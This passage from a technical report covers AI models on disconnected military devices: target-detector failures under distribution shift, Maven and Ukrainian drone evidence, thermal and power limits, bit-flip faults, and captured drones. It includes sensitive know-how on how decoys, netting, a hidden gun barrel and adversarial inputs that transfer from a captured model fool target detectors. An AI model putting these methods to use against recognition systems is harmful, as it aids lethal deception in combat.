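A digital signature prevents this without a network connection. Headquarters computes the signature from the update and a secret key, and the laptop checks it with a matching public key installed before deployment. A common type adds only 64 bytes, which take less than a hundredth of a second to send. Capturing the laptop doesn't give the enemy the headquarters key, but it may give them the key the company uses to sign its own position reports.

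The enemy could still record a genuine update and rebroadcast it a month later, and its signature would be valid. Headquarters therefore has to sign the version number and expiry date along with the update, and the laptop has to reject any update with a lower version number than the one it holds. If headquarters signs a wrong grid reference, every laptop will accept it, and the correction has to go out under a higher version number.

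## Preparing for battlefield conditions unlike the training data

Snow can make a drone's detector fail even if the detector is the newest version and has a valid signature. Developers train and test a model on examples from particular places, seasons and sensors. Researchers call a difference between those examples and the data encountered in use a distribution shift. A connected unit can send puzzling images to the rear and get a retrained model back. Without a link, the unit has to prepare for the shift before it leaves or notice it without help.

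### Three kinds of change

In the table, *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is what it really shows, such as a tank or a tractor. *P* stands for probability.

| What changes | In symbols | Examples | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | *P*(*x*) changes, but the same image still has the same right label | Smoke, snow, a thermal camera | Training images from those conditions |
| How common each class is | *P*(*y*) changes, but each class looks the same | Few tanks among many farm vehicles | Corrected scores or a new alarm threshold |
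| What a class looks like | *P*(*x* given *y*) changes for some classes | Decoys, netting, new equipment | New labelled examples |

Smoke and snow change how both tanks and tractors look in images. Switching to a thermal camera is a bigger change because it records heat instead of visible light, so a tank that has stood cold all night may be almost invisible. Damaged vehicles are harder to classify. A tank that has lost its turret looks different and may no longer be a target, so developers have to decide whether to give wrecks their own label.

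The enemy chooses decoys and netting, and can change them again once the detector has adapted. An enemy with a captured copy of the detector could test new netting against it. Suppose 95 of every 100 tank-shaped objects are real tanks, and the enemy then sets out inflatable ones until only half are real. The pictures may look the same as before, but the detector should now give a 50% probability of a tank instead of 95%. Fixing this requires labelled pictures of decoys, or a second sensor that detects a difference such as engine heat, rather than more pictures of real tanks.

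### When targets become rare

Suppose a company builds a detector that finds 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 5% of other objects. The company tests it on a range where 20% of the objects are targets, then flies it over farmland where 1% are.

| Of 1,000 objects | Test range, 20% targets | Farmland, 1% targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 40 of 800 | About 50 of 990 |
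| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 15% |

The detector works equally well in both places, but over the farmland most of its alarms are wrong. If it finds a share *s* of targets, raises false alarms on a share *f* of other objects, and a share *π* of all objects are targets, then

share of alarms that are right = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

To get back to 82% over the farmland while still finding 90% of targets, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. Raising the alarm threshold could achieve that rate, but the detector would then miss more targets.

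If only the frequency of targets has changed, software can correct the detector's scores without retraining. It converts each score to odds, then multiplies by the new odds of a target divided by the old odds. For example, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a target were 20 to 80 on the range and are 1 to 99 over the farmland, so the corrected odds are about 0.36 to 1, which is a score of 27%. This works only if the original scores were well calibrated.

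The company also has to know the new frequency. It can estimate it from *r*, the share of objects that set off an alarm:

*π* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Over the farmland, *r* is 5.85%, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if dust raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% and nobody notices, the formula gives 2.2%. The estimate is least reliable when targets are rare, which is when the company most needs it.

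Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in satellite images, had a similar problem. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area 10 km by 10 km would have 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 Russian vehicles (an invented figure) and Maven found them all, fewer than one detection in twenty would be correct.

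### Maven in the jungle and the snow

Maven ran largely on distant servers, with far more computing power and technical help than a drone's detector has. Its models still became less accurate when the surroundings changed. *Point, click, destroy* reports that their success rate was 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy there fell to 30% or lower.

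When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models had trouble with snow and tanks, and couldn't distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe staff calling Microsoft and AWS to get better algorithms overnight. The scores recovered, though Manson gives no final figure and told The Wire China that the recovery took time.

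In the best-known comparison with people, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by York (2024) in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that drop people would have shared. It also leaves out false alarms. Manson says Maven's developers struggled to test accuracy partly because they had no human baseline, so the 84% probably comes from one particular comparison.

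*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven has since spread through the US armed forces and that NATO has acquired its own version. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs part of the project, claims on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that accuracy has improved "to meet or exceed human" performance, but gives no numbers. More usefully, the agency has started to accredit image models against formal criteria and has introduced a standard model card, which describes a model and its performance. MeriTalk reports that two models had passed. A card would help a unit heading into snow most if it gave separate results for snow.

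The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today, but the underlying difficulty remains. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that even after a huge effort to photograph Chinese ships, accuracy was not good enough, and that a little spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. She also says in the podcast that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American autonomous drones she investigated. Maven recovered in Ukraine because its staff had fresh satellite images and suppliers they could call, neither of which a disconnected unit would have.

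### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the most evidence about models that run on the drone itself, but much of it concerns guidance rather than recognition. In "last-mile" guidance, the pilot finds and confirms a target, then locks the drone onto it, and an onboard computer steers the final approach. The tracker has to follow a patch of the image but doesn't have to classify it as a tank or a tractor.

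Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate is credible and comes from people close to the fighting, but some of them sell the equipment, and it isn't from a controlled trial. Highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30–50% of strikes, according to the report, so they would gain much less. A strike within a "reasonable radius" counts as a success, even if it misses the vulnerable part of the tank.

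The 70–80% figure is good evidence that onboard guidance helps against jamming and pilot error, but much weaker evidence that a model can recognise a vehicle in unfamiliar conditions. CSIS reports recognition ranges of up to 2 km in optimal conditions but an average of 1 km in combat, and lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns among the remaining problems. It says in one place that AI counters decoys and in another that decoys confuse recognition algorithms. It gives no error rates for either claim, so a unit should assume that decoys will fool its detector until it has tested the detector against them.

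The manufacturer ZIR says its module locks on from 1 km away, engages vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h and is accurate to about 90 cm. CSIS describes these as the product's features but cites no independent test of them.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the country's defence technology accelerator, reported a trial that tested drones from seven makers on the same task. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving target more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* identifies the target as a lightly armoured vehicle. Each maker needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

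The trial is better evidence than a maker's own claim, but three attempts per module are very few. If a module hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing, with at least two hits in three, is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so one that misses half the time would pass half the time. If all seven modules were equally good, the hit rate that best fits six passes would be about 76%, but anything from about 45% to 96% would be plausible. Neither account mentions snow, smoke, decoys or jamming. The ministry tested the modules independently of their makers, but it is also the buyer and is promoting the technology.

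Ukraine's Ministry of Defense says that hits by AI-guided drones have increased tenfold since the start of the year. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes this as a tenfold rise in strikes. Either way, the figure is a count, and the hit rate hasn't improved if units also flew ten times as many of these drones.

Experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still want an operator involved. One warns that a system error on a 200 km drone flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the drone compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand and doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. Hetman is right that a neural network's performance depends on the examples it learned from, although it doesn't literally look through stored pictures.

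In March 2026, Ukraine announced that its allies could train drone software on its battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* describes constantly updated datasets, which Ukraine's defence minister says include millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, plans to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage.

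These data should help detectors recognize Russian vehicles in Ukrainian weather, but a detector trained only on them could fail in a jungle, as Maven's desert models did. The footage may also underrepresent the worst conditions, because a drone that loses its video link and crashes may leave no recording.

### Transcripts, slang and missing fields

Language models have a similar problem. The military test sets for EdgeRunner 20B consist of written questions, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the model can handle a command post's radio transcripts, slang and half-finished reports.

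According to CSIS, the Ukrainian system Griselda extracts names, places and events from intercepted Russian audio and from group chats, some of which receive thousands of messages a day in no standard format. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that it reduces human labour by 99%, but CSIS gives no error rate. Griselda also feeds its results into Ukraine's shared battlefield system, so its use doesn't show how well a small model would perform on a laptop with no network connection.

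Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

(substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

In an invented example, a patrol radios a 20-word message: "Two trucks at the north bridge, no crew seen, engine cold, we will hold here until the relief arrives tonight." If the software transcribes "no crew seen" as "new crew seen", its word error rate is 5%. Dropping the "the" before "north" gives the same rate, but only the first mistake could send soldiers towards the trucks expecting a fight.

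If the speech recogniser drops a "no", the language model can't recover it from the text, however capable it is. The software should keep the recording, link each line of a summary to the matching moment, and highlight words the speech recogniser marked as low-confidence. An officer can then check a line by replaying a few seconds of audio instead of the recording of the whole patrol.

Slang is easier to fix. If a company calls its ammunition trailer "the bakery", a model may file a request to restock it under food. A glossary of 50 such terms would take up perhaps 750 tokens, few enough to include with every report. Replacing the terms automatically is riskier, because a report may use "the bakery" to mean an actual bakery.

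Dialects and mixed languages are harder. Many Ukrainians mix Ukrainian and Russian in one sentence, and software that picks one language for the whole message may mishandle words in the other. Spellings rare in the training data also break into more tokens, which slows the model and probably makes errors more likely. The company can't assume a test in standard English covers these cases, especially if the model is compressed.

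When a report is missing a field, the model may fill it in. For example, if a patrol forgets to give the time of a sighting, the model may copy the time from the report above into its summary. As with the fuel estimate, ordinary software should check for required fields before the model runs, and here it can enter "not given" where one is empty.

The company can measure this by giving the model the same 100 reports twice, once as received and once after a person has corrected them. Suppose the model handles 92 of the corrected reports properly but only 78 of the originals. If it got 16 reports right only when they were corrected and 2 right only as received, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The messy input causes the 14-point gap, while the model causes the 8 errors on the corrected reports, so a better microphone might help this company more than a better model.

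### Testing by condition

Preparation starts with a list of conditions the unit expects, drawn up by people who know the area, the sensors and the enemy. Even four kinds of weather, two cameras, two backgrounds and three states of the vehicle (bare, netted or damaged) make 48 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would mean 4,800 to label. Labeling can start with the most likely combinations and those in which a mistake would do the most harm.

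Labelling images takes a lot of work. Training a single Maven algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson told The Wire China that volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images.

Where real pictures are scarce, software can add fog or snow to existing ones. This is cheap and useful for training, but a detector that learns to handle artificial snow can still fail on real snow, with its vehicle tracks and glare. CEPA argues that no simulation or peacetime exercise can replicate what Ukraine offers. That may be true of enemy tactics, but real snow is easier to find. Even one afternoon of photographing the company's own trucks in snow would provide a more trustworthy test than a thousand edited pictures.

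Developers should keep all frames from one flight in either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so splitting a flight between the two would test the detector on near-copies of its training images.

They should then report results separately for each condition. The table uses invented figures and counts 1,000 images in each column on the right.

| Condition | Accuracy | Images in the test | Images on a winter patrol |
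|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 95% | 800 | 100 |
| Smoke | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Snow | 50% | 60 | 700 |
| Thermal camera | 60% | 40 | 100 |
| All conditions | | 89.4% right | 58.5% right |

The overall score of 89.4% mostly reflects the detector's accuracy on clear days. On the winter patrol, the detector gets only 58.5% right, although its accuracy in each condition hasn't changed. The snow result is also uncertain, because 60 images give a margin of error of about 13 points either way. About 400 independent images would reduce that to 5 points.

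### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No list of battlefield conditions will be complete, so the company also needs software that detects when an input is unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method flags an input when the model's highest probability for any label is low, but a model can also assign a high probability to a label for something that wasn't in its training data.

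Part of the reason is in the softmax formula. In the distillation example, raw scores of 6, 4 and 1 for three kinds of vehicle made a tank 88% likely. Scores of 2, 0 and −3 also give 88%, because only the differences between them count. Yet the lower scores may mean that the image doesn't resemble any of the three classes. An energy score keeps this information:

log Σ exp(*vᵢ*)

It gives 6.1 for the first image and 2.1 for the second, so a threshold of 4 would flag the second as unfamiliar.

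Another method stores the detector's internal activations for training images and flags a new image if its activations are far from even the nearest stored ones. Storing 256 numbers for each of 10,000 images takes about 5 MB at 16 bits per number, which a drone's computer can easily hold.

These methods usually work well on images very different from the training data, such as those taken through a mud-covered lens. They work much less well on images similar to the training data, such as those showing a new type of armoured vehicle among familiar ones. Results also vary between models, as they did with Ferdous's confidence thresholds under severe glare.

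Such a detector will miss some changes. A good inflatable tank resembles the training images because its makers designed it to. If tanks become rare, each picture still looks familiar, so nothing warns the company that most of its alarms are now false. The detector can also flag harmless differences, such as a tank in front of an unusual building, and a crew that sees too many of these warnings may start to ignore them.

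For text, software can measure the probability the language model assigns to each token in a message. Heavy dialect or a badly garbled transcript would get low probabilities, but "new crew seen" is an ordinary phrase and would probably not be flagged.

Unfamiliar conditions are easier to detect from many images than from one. Suppose the software flags 5% of images in familiar conditions and 15% in light snow. In 200 images from familiar conditions, the crew would expect about 10 flags, and 30 would be very unlikely by chance if the images were independent. Frames from one flight aren't independent, so the software should sample them some distance apart. If the number of flags is unusually high, the crew can stop relying on the detector for the day or go back to watching the video themselves.

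### Retraining and carrying alternatives

Flagged images are worth saving for retraining, along with a random sample of unflagged ones to reveal errors the software failed to flag. Someone has to label both sets. Training only on the new images can make the detector worse in the old conditions, so the developers should mix in earlier images and repeat the test for every condition. For example, retraining might help a winter patrol by raising accuracy in snow from 50% to 80%, but make the detector less reliable in a burning town by lowering accuracy in smoke from 80% to 60%.

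A unit that expects to lose its network connection can avoid some of the errors caused by unfamiliar conditions by carrying several detectors. At 50 MB each, versions for clear weather, snow and thermal cameras would need only 150 MB, and the crew could test them before departure. The software can detect which camera is running and choose the thermal version automatically. The operator can select the snow version when they see snow.

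## Keeping the device running through heat, low power and hardware faults

A well-prepared model is no help if its computer shuts down. Heat and a low battery mostly make a local model slower, which its users will notice, but a hardware fault can change an answer without any sign of an error.

### From heat to slow answers

A processor turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. When the cooling can't keep up, the device lowers its clock speed, so every answer takes longer. Engineers call this thermal throttling. If the temperature keeps rising, the device switches itself off.

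In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 minutes on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The clocks held steady for the first 22 minutes. Then, at 98.6 °C, the graphics processor slowed by 6.7%. Further cuts followed, and the clocks stayed low until the researchers restarted the equipment. From the 45th minute on, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times its reference level, but each later token took only 11% longer. This is probably because processing the input takes a lot of calculation, while generating output depends more on how fast the weights arrive from memory. A ten-minute demonstration would have ended before the slowdown began, and a test that counted only tokens per second would have missed most of the effect.

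A vehicle can get much hotter than that chamber. Lu and colleagues cite temperatures of 61 to 80 °C for computers in car boots in direct sun. Other software, such as a busy mapping program, also brings throttling closer, because the processors share a heat sink. When the main processor warmed by 1 °C under load, the graphics processor warmed by 0.72 °C.

*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested four devices, each running a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each device wrote 20 long answers in a row, with one-second pauses, in a room at about 22 °C.

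| Device | Peak tokens per second | Sustained | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | Heat |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, screen off | 12.2 | 10.4 | Heat |
| Laptop with an RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | Battery power |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H accelerator | 6.9 | 6.9 | Memory speed |

The iPhone lost over 40% of its speed and the Galaxy 15%. The laptop didn't overheat, but on battery it limited its graphics processor to about 34 W of a possible 75 W. The researchers tested only one unit of each device, and the software differed between devices, so the table is better evidence that sustained speed can be far below peak speed than it is of how the devices rank.

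A power limit can prevent throttling, at least in mild conditions. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports no throttling in any run on a Jetson Orin NX limited to 15 W. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026), a Jetson with the same limit peaked at 53 to 56 °C while running small language models. If the room was at about 22 °C, the chip ran a little over 30 °C hotter than the air. In a compartment at 65 °C, the same rise would bring the chip close to the temperature at which Lu and colleagues' board began to throttle.

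### Time and energy per answer

FitzGerald and colleagues assume an average of 2,625 output tokens per answer, based on their military tests and including the model's written reasoning. They measured gpt-oss-20b, the base of EdgeRunner 20B, at 23 tokens per second on a MacBook Air M3. One answer therefore takes about 114 seconds to write. At an assumed 25 W, it uses

25 W × 114 s / 3,600 = 0.79 Wh,

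so a 150 Wh battery would give about 190 answers, or six hours of continuous writing.

The model also has to read its input, which FitzGerald and colleagues assume is 10,890 tokens: 2,000 from retrieved documents, 1,000 of standing instructions and 7,890 of earlier conversation. The MacBook read 365 tokens per second, so this adds 30 seconds. If the software caches the earlier conversation, the model has to read only the new part.

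| Case, at 25 W throughout | Time | Energy | Answers from 150 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 2,625 tokens | 114 s | 0.79 Wh | 190 |
| The same at half speed | 228 s | 1.6 Wh | 95 |
| Read 10,890 tokens and write 2,625 | 144 s | 1.0 Wh | 150 |
| Read 3,000 tokens and write 500 | 30 s | 0.21 Wh | 720 |

A throttled processor draws less power, so the number of answers at half speed would probably be between 95 and 190. The MacBook Air has no fan, and a short benchmark doesn't show how long it can sustain 23 tokens per second. At the invented company's 10 tokens per second, writing the answer would take more than four minutes.

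The 25 W figure is a guess and works out to 1.1 joules per token. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) estimates 2.0 joules per token for an 11-billion-parameter model on an Apple M2 Pro chip, or 2.7 for the whole computer. That estimate uses the chip's rated power rather than a measurement. The model in EdgeRunner's test may need less energy because it uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, but the company could easily get half as many answers as the table suggests.

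Measurements of the processor alone can also be misleading. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, the laptop used 12% of its battery in about six minutes of work. At that rate the battery would last less than an hour, but the researchers estimate two to three hours. They also report that a Raspberry Pi drew under 2 W while working but about 3.5 W when idle, so the working figure probably leaves something out. The company should time its own laptop from a full battery to an empty one, with the screen on and the usual programs running.

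### Saving power

The simplest way to save power is to have the model write less, but shorter reasoning can reduce accuracy, as it did for EdgeRunner 20B on the general military test set. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend medium reasoning effort as the best balance between accuracy and speed.

A smaller model also saves energy. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) found that, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used a seventh as much energy per token as one with 14 billion. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (2025) reported that Llama 3.2 used as little as 0.0017 Wh per multiple-choice question on a smaller Jetson. A small model may be good enough to sort patrol reports, but it stores fewer facts and needs to be tested separately.

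Lowering the clock speed saves energy only up to a point. One setting that Lu and colleagues tried drew 36% less power and took 17% longer per token, so each token used about a quarter less energy. It also more than doubled the time before the board reached its throttling range. But *Pagoda* (2025) reports a case where a much slower setting used more energy. A batch of work for BERT, an older language model, used about 119 joules when it ran for 1.9 seconds at 62.2 W, and about 260 joules when it ran for 16.7 seconds at 15.6 W. Parts of the board draw power however slowly the processor works, so very long runs can cancel the saving.

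The company can set battery and temperature limits before it leaves barracks. For example, the laptop could switch to low reasoning effort at 50% charge and to a small model at 30%, then keep the last 20% for the radio and maps. It could also reduce its power at 90 °C, before the hardware throttles at 98 °C. The screen should show which setting is active, because settings that save power can also change how often the model is right.

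Software can also predict how much heat the coming work will produce and adjust the clocks and the workload in advance. Lu and colleagues built a system that does this. At 65 °C, it cut the wait for the first token by 41% and the time per later token by 12%, compared with the same serving software without it. The system has to learn the thermal behaviour of the particular device, so a fixed power limit is easier for a company to set up and check.

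### How a flipped bit changes a weight

Computers store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A soft error flips a bit without permanently damaging the hardware. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, list particle strikes, voltage noise and ageing parts among the causes. They add that running a chip at reduced voltage to save energy makes flips more likely.

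They give typical error rates of 1 to 10 wrong bits per trillion for protected memory in data centres, and 1 to 10 per million for hardware exposed to radiation. The company's 11.25 GB model file contains 90 billion bits, so at the lowest of these rates it would contain 0.09 wrong bits on average. The rates have no time unit, so they don't show how often a bit would flip in a laptop's memory.

The damage depends mostly on which bit flips. The bfloat16 format stores a number's size as an exponent, and a weight of 0.5 has the exponent 126, which stands for 2^(126 − 127). Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the same weight only changes it to about 0.504. In float16, which has a shorter exponent, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

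A single bit flip can change a 4-bit integer weight by at most 8 steps, or 1.6 with the scale of 0.2 from the earlier rounding example. But if 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, a flip in the scale affects all of them, and flipping its top exponent bit could make them 65,536 times too large. The weights and their scale take up 144 bits together, so about one random flip in 144 would hit that bit.

### How often a fault changes the answer

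Most bit flips have no visible effect, because a small error in one of the thousands of numbers being added rarely changes which token scores highest. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the calculations of six language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, a single flip had a visible effect in 21.7% of runs, usually a crash. Many crashes happened because the flip corrupted a memory address, so the program tried to use a location that didn't exist.

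Silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but with a changed output, was much rarer. Chai and colleagues found 200 cases in 18,000 runs (3,000 on each of six models), or about 1.1%. They counted any changed token, so not all of these were wrong answers. In one case, a bit flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37, and the error spread through later calculations. When they always flipped the top exponent bit, the rate of silent corruption rose to about 24% for the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models.

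A fault in a stored weight can do more harm than one in a single calculation, because the model reuses the weight for every token. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one bit flip at a time into three models on 13 tasks. On a programming test, the models averaged 42.4% without faults. The average fell to 40.2% with a calculation fault while the model was reading the prompt, and to 38.2% with a weight fault. On school arithmetic, the largest average loss was about two points.

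Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests in float16. They found that quantized integers resisted bit flips best and bfloat16 worst, so the company's 4-bit weights should be safer than the 16-bit originals. The exception is the scales that the weights share.

Faults that leave the text readable matter most to a command post. Wen and colleagues found that high error rates produced gibberish, while at low rates the corrupted answers were mostly fluent text with faulty logic. However, at the lowest rate they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights would average only one flipped bit in every nine trials, so many of the logical errors counted at that rate may have been the model's ordinary mistakes.

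Vision models can suffer silent errors too. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests of graphics processors running object detectors in a neutron beam. Only some of the errors changed what the network detected. One particle could disturb several parallel calculations, so tests that flip a single bit may understate the damage. On a drone, a fault in one calculation may spoil only one video frame, and software can ignore that error if it requires a vehicle to appear in several frames. But a damaged weight could make the detector miss the same vehicle in every frame.

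### Safeguards and their costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that it can use to repair errors. A common design adds 8 bits to every 64, which takes 12.5% more memory, and can correct one wrong bit or detect two. Many laptops don't have it, so the company would have to ask for it when buying. *ReaLM* (2025) treats this kind of memory as effective against memory faults and concentrates on calculation errors, which such memory can't correct. Huang and colleagues warn that some graphics processors and on-chip memories lack full protection.

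A checksum on the model file detects damage in storage. Software computes a short code from the whole file and compares it with the code recorded when the file was known to be good. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) used a checksum to confirm that two test boards had identical model files. Reading the company's 11.25 GB file at an assumed 1 GB per second would take about 11 seconds at each start. The check won't detect a bit that flips after loading, but reloading the model from the good file removes the error.

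Checksums can also test calculations. Suppose a layer multiplies two rows of inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the weights 5 and 6. The results should be 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the input rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the same weights should also give 56. If the two totals differ, the calculation has an error. Huang and colleagues protected only the most sensitive layers and prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from faults, with about a third of the computation that full protection would need. They estimated the computation by counting operations rather than timing them. The method misses a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both totals use the same wrong weight.

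A range check stops the model, or limits the value, when an activation is far outside the range seen in testing. It would catch a value of 6.8 × 10^37 but not a change from 0.2 to 0.3. The check adds a comparison for each value it examines, and developers have to record the normal ranges first. If they set the limits too tight, unusual but valid inputs will trigger the check.

The first token is especially sensitive to calculation faults, so Huang and colleagues also generated it twice and compared the results. This caught 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%. This check works best when the software always picks the most probable token, because otherwise two fault-free runs can differ.

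Known-answer self-tests can find lasting damage that the other checks miss. Before deployment, the company records the model's exact outputs for a set of questions, using the settings and software it will carry. The laptop reruns the questions each morning and reports any change in the outputs. Sixty answers of 20 tokens each would take two minutes at 10 tokens per second and use about 0.8 Wh at 25 W. If a damaged weight changes 5% of answers, 60 questions have about a 95% chance of revealing it, compared with 64% for 20 questions.

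The next self-test will miss a fault that affects only one calculation, because the fault will already be gone. For a question with serious consequences, the staff can generate the whole answer twice with the same settings and compare the outputs. At the MacBook's speeds, the second run would take almost two and a half minutes and use 1 Wh.

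## Limiting the damage when a device is captured

Checksums and self-tests protect a model only while its owners still have the device. If a soldier loses an encrypted radio, the other units change their keys so that the lost radio can no longer decrypt their messages. Designers make the radio's security depend on keeping the key secret because a key is easy to replace.

A captured model is harder to deal with than captured keys. The captor gains white-box access, meaning it has the model's weights and structure, not just its outputs. Enemy engineers can run the model undetected for weeks, until they know which vehicles it misses and which reports it misreads. Every unit that runs the same weights will make the same mistakes, and changing the keys won't correct them.

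### What captors have recovered

Public accounts of captured AI drones mostly describe hardware. A chip indicates roughly how large a model the weapon can run, but not where that model fails. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published its findings on the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the directorate's claim that the drone can find and select targets by itself. The drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and a 128 GB drive that may hold terrain images for navigation, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that the HUR found the same kind of computer in a Shahed drone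 that month. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports another in a cruise missile in August 2026.

Ukrainian experts have also recovered software from V2U drones. Bondar (2026) writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the drone "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5 network, a publicly available type of detector. The software suggested that Russian engineers were working on courier and logistics versions, so the captured drones revealed plans as well as current abilities.

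On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone's computer was unencrypted. Ukrainian experts viewed its terrain images and examined code that, they said, showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack, though knowing the target types does not by itself reveal the system's weaknesses. The newspaper's reporters photographed computers from two other drones, so the account of this one relies on Ukrainian officials.

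Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces captured an American-made Hornet drone, took it apart, and copied its hardware but not its software. That is reassuring if true, but a Ukrainian outlet can't easily know what Russian engineers read from the drone's storage.

These accounts show that captors have recovered chips, stored images and code, but not that anyone has run a recovered model. An army should still plan for that possibility, because a captor with a working copy would have good reason to keep it secret.

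A device can also be exposed without falling behind enemy lines. A Russian group published a 49-page analysis of the Bumblebee, another AI drone used in Ukraine. According to DroneXL (2026), its author traced one photograph to a Reddit user who had found a broken Bumblebee in the garbage at a National Guard facility in Michigan. Scrapped devices therefore need the same protection as fielded ones.

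### Why one model's mistakes appear in another

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. If it also causes an error in a second model, it has transferred. This happens because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on similar features.

Suppose three detectors score each image on two features, a gun barrel and tracks. Each detector adds its own weights for the features it detects, then subtracts 1.5. A positive score means "tank".

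| Detector | Weight on barrel | Weight on tracks | Score with barrel visible | Score with barrel hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, captured | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B, a close relative | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| C, trained differently | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Hiding the tank's barrel defeats model A and also model B, which the enemy has never seen. Model C still detects the tank because it depends mostly on the tracks. Real networks combine thousands of features, and an adversarial input may change many of them slightly, but the same reasoning applies.

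### Transfer between related models

Quantization sometimes stops transfer, but it can also enlarge the change an enemy makes. If software rounds values to steps of 0.2, then 0.42 becomes 0.4. Raising the value to 0.47 has no effect, because that also rounds to 0.4. But raising it to 0.51 gives 0.6, so rounding turns a change of 0.09 into one of 0.2.

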